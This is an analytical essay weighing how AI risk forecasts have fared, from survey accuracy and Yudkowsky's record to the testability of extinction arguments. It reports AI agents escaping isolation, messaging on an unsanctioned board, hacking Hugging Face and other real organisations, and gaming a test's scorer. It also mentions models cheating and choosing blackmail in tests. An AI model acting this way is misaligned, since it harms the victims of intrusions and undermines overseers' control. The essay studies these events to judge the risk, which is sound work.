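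A survey forecasting AI progress in 2025 erred in both directions, even though it looked only 12 months ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the survey, which was run by the group AI Digest. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against an actual 81%) and underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

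A forecast can also be right in most of its parts and still badly wrong overall. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when powerful AI would arrive. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about fourfold at her rate and 243-fold at his.

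*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, finds three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that freely available models would fall away), two open and two too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes a later miss harder to excuse. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is easier still to score because it gives each of ten tasks a probability of about 80% or 20%. If those probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage about five of the tasks by the end of the year.

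### Agents that entered real systems

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents these companies used internally, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

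In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had sanctioned. About 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, the first in April, during tests it had set up incorrectly.

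METR's warning is the closest match to these events. Before the Hugging Face attack, METR identified the kind of system, the place and the fact that it could happen without humans knowing. But the word "plausibly" doesn't give a probability, and METR was describing what agents could already do, not predicting a break-in at another company. Anthropic's earliest breach came before the end of the period METR's report covers, so the warning may have partly described something that was already happening.

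*AI 2027* was right about AI's hacking ability but too reassuring about its behaviour. It predicted that training agents to write code and browse the web would also make them good hackers. *AI 2027 Tracker* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before the scenario's AI did. The scenario also said that systems in everyday use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible counterexample, though users' prompts were partly responsible.

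The incidents disprove the claim that AI agents always stay within the limits their makers set. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because both sides of that debate can explain them. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, had rejected predictions of extinction but named reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success, as a plausible risk. They could see the break-in as a serious example of a familiar fault that engineers can now study and fix, while people who expect catastrophe could see it as an early case of agents pursuing aims their makers did not choose.

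Suppose a reader considers these two theories equally likely. If the chance of such an incident by now was 90% under the catastrophic theory and 60% under the other, the incident should raise the reader's confidence in the catastrophic theory from 50% to 60%. It would be stronger evidence if supporters of one theory had predicted it and supporters of the other had ruled it out. To judge how common the behaviour is, researchers would also need to count the tests in which agents stayed within their limits.

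### Have people misused AI as predicted?

In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that, according to Astral Codex Ten, did not materialise. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* authors acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared". This miss is informative because Kokotajlo forecast the speed of AI progress well. He was better at predicting how capable the systems would become than how people would use them or how much effect that use would have.

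The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. The AI Futures Project judged its bioweapons warning to be on track because OpenAI had raised its models' biological risk rating to "High" and Anthropic had adopted stricter ASL-3 safeguards. But the companies may have taken these precautions because the danger is real, or only because nobody could rule it out.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested more directly whether AI improved novices' performance in laboratory biology. It found no significant difference on its main measure. That counts against warnings that chatbots were already turning beginners into capable biologists. But AI may still have made a difference, since a trial can easily miss a modest effect when few people succeed at a task. For example, if AI doubled the true success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 75 people in each group would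 usually find no significant difference.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Because it studied novices, it also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. The warning that AI could give terrorists substantial help is therefore unresolved. If the companies' safeguards work, it may end up as a heeded warning, like the one about Y2K.

### Have the warners cried wolf?

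Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at the DealBook event where Sarah Guo spoke that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing systems that do not end the world. The Effective Altruism Forum writer who checked fears about trains and electricity also collected five such accusations, including Roose's. None of them cited a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false.

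The writer then asked on Twitter for examples and received none that qualified. The search was biased, as the writer admits, because most of their followers share their view and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. Still, critics had an easy chance to embarrass the other side and did not produce a qualifying example.

They did produce examples of excessive caution. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, arguing that such models could threaten human existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit. The writer calls the limit a mistake but not a false prediction, because proposing a rule against a possible danger is different from predicting that the danger will occur. That distinction is sound, though anyone proposing such a rule must think the danger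 likely enough to justify it.

Several alleged false alarms have not reached their deadlines. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Under a stricter proposed test, the charge of crying wolf will be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears by about 2035. Many other warnings give no date, so nobody can score them.

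GPT-2 is a common example of a false alarm. People say that in 2019 OpenAI called this language model too dangerous to release, yet its text now looks primitive. OpenAI's stated fears were about misleading news, impersonation and spam, not a global catastrophe. It released the model in stages and published the full version later that year, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The fear that GPT-2 itself would cause serious harm looks mistaken, but the model was too weak to test the general warning that people would use AI to deceive others. Delaying the release for some months to study the problem was also a small precaution, which could have been reasonable even if harm was unlikely.

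### Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has done more than almost anyone to popularise the fear of extinction from AI, and he now regards such extinction as nearly certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argues that Yudkowsky's record gives no reason to trust his estimate more than those of other well-informed people. Garfinkel calls his own examples "cherry-picked" and says a full review would look better for Yudkowsky.

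| Date | Yudkowsky's claim | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and lead to extinction by default | It did not arrive |
| 2001 | His team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would probably build an AI that rewrote itself and rapidly transformed the world | Unresolved, but progress so far has needed vast computing power |
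| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI risk justified roughly a 50% chance of doom | Disputed |
| 2016 | Mathematical results about consistent choice say much about how advanced AI will behave | Disputed |

Garfinkel regards only the first two as clear failures. Yudkowsky made the 2008 claim in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, saying that economic output could plausibly rise by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel thinks this claim needed much stronger evidence than Yudkowsky gave.

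Commenters objected that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. He had also described the 2001 dates as "only a guess". Garfinkel replied that the nanotechnology fear deserves weight because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one, and because Yudkowsky helped to found an institute partly in response to it. Learning from the mistake should restore some trust in Yudkowsky, but the forecast still counts as part of his record.

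Another commenter compared the post to hiring an investigator to find every bad thing done by Alice, a woman with a reputation for goodness. As with the four failed forecasts that Aird examined, the list means little unless readers know how hard the investigator searched. A short list might even improve their opinion of her. Garfinkel later explained that he had picked the first examples that came to mind and should have said so in the post.

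Another objection was that people who open up new subjects make more mistakes than people who never say anything bold. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker is not necessarily a good judge of probabilities, which seems right. Yudkowsky's early attention to AI makes his arguments worth studying, but his two failed forecasts are a reason not to adopt his near-certainty on trust. His later record is hard to score because he has said he avoids naming particular years.

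### Can anyone test the warning of extinction?

Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a more basic complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give a superhuman AI strange goals, and that it will kill everyone while pursuing them. The critics write that if this theory makes predictions only about future superhuman systems, nobody can test it on existing ones.

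Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing systems, including models that cheated on programming tasks or chose blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and blackmail are human vices, so these cases suggest human motives instead of alien ones. They also say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals. The critics object that this treats friendly behavior as a reason for suspicion.

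The comparison is only partly fair. We trust the colleague because we have long experience with people who share food, and we have no such experience with superhuman AI. But if friendly behaviour does not count against the theory, unfriendly behaviour should not count strongly in its favour unless its supporters say beforehand what they expect.

The critics also dispute the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution could shape human desires only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think it is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very probably come to condemn it too. This argument weakens their own charge that the theory is untestable. If training reliably produces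 the intended goals, the theory is wrong about something researchers can study today, so at least part of it can be tested.

In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky (2016) broke his warning into separate statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. One was that an intelligent system could pursue almost any simply specified goal. Splitting the warning this way lets critics dispute individual statements, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

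One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that a logical argument is also evidence, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That is a good reason not to dismiss the warning for lack of a precedent, but it does not justify near-certainty, because people who reason carefully from plausible premises can still reach false conclusions. Another commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed consequences. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but the two sides could bet on what they expect to happen sooner.

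The book's title is conditional on somebody building superhuman AI, which nobody has yet done, so the warning is unresolved. Living safely alongside such an AI for long enough would show the warning to be false, but that test would expose everyone to the danger. Like LeCun and his critics, the two sides disagree about whether engineers could learn from failures. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think that corrections made before AI can overpower humanity may fail afterwards. The Hugging Face attack is compatible with both views, because the agents escaped their limits but people were still able to stop them.
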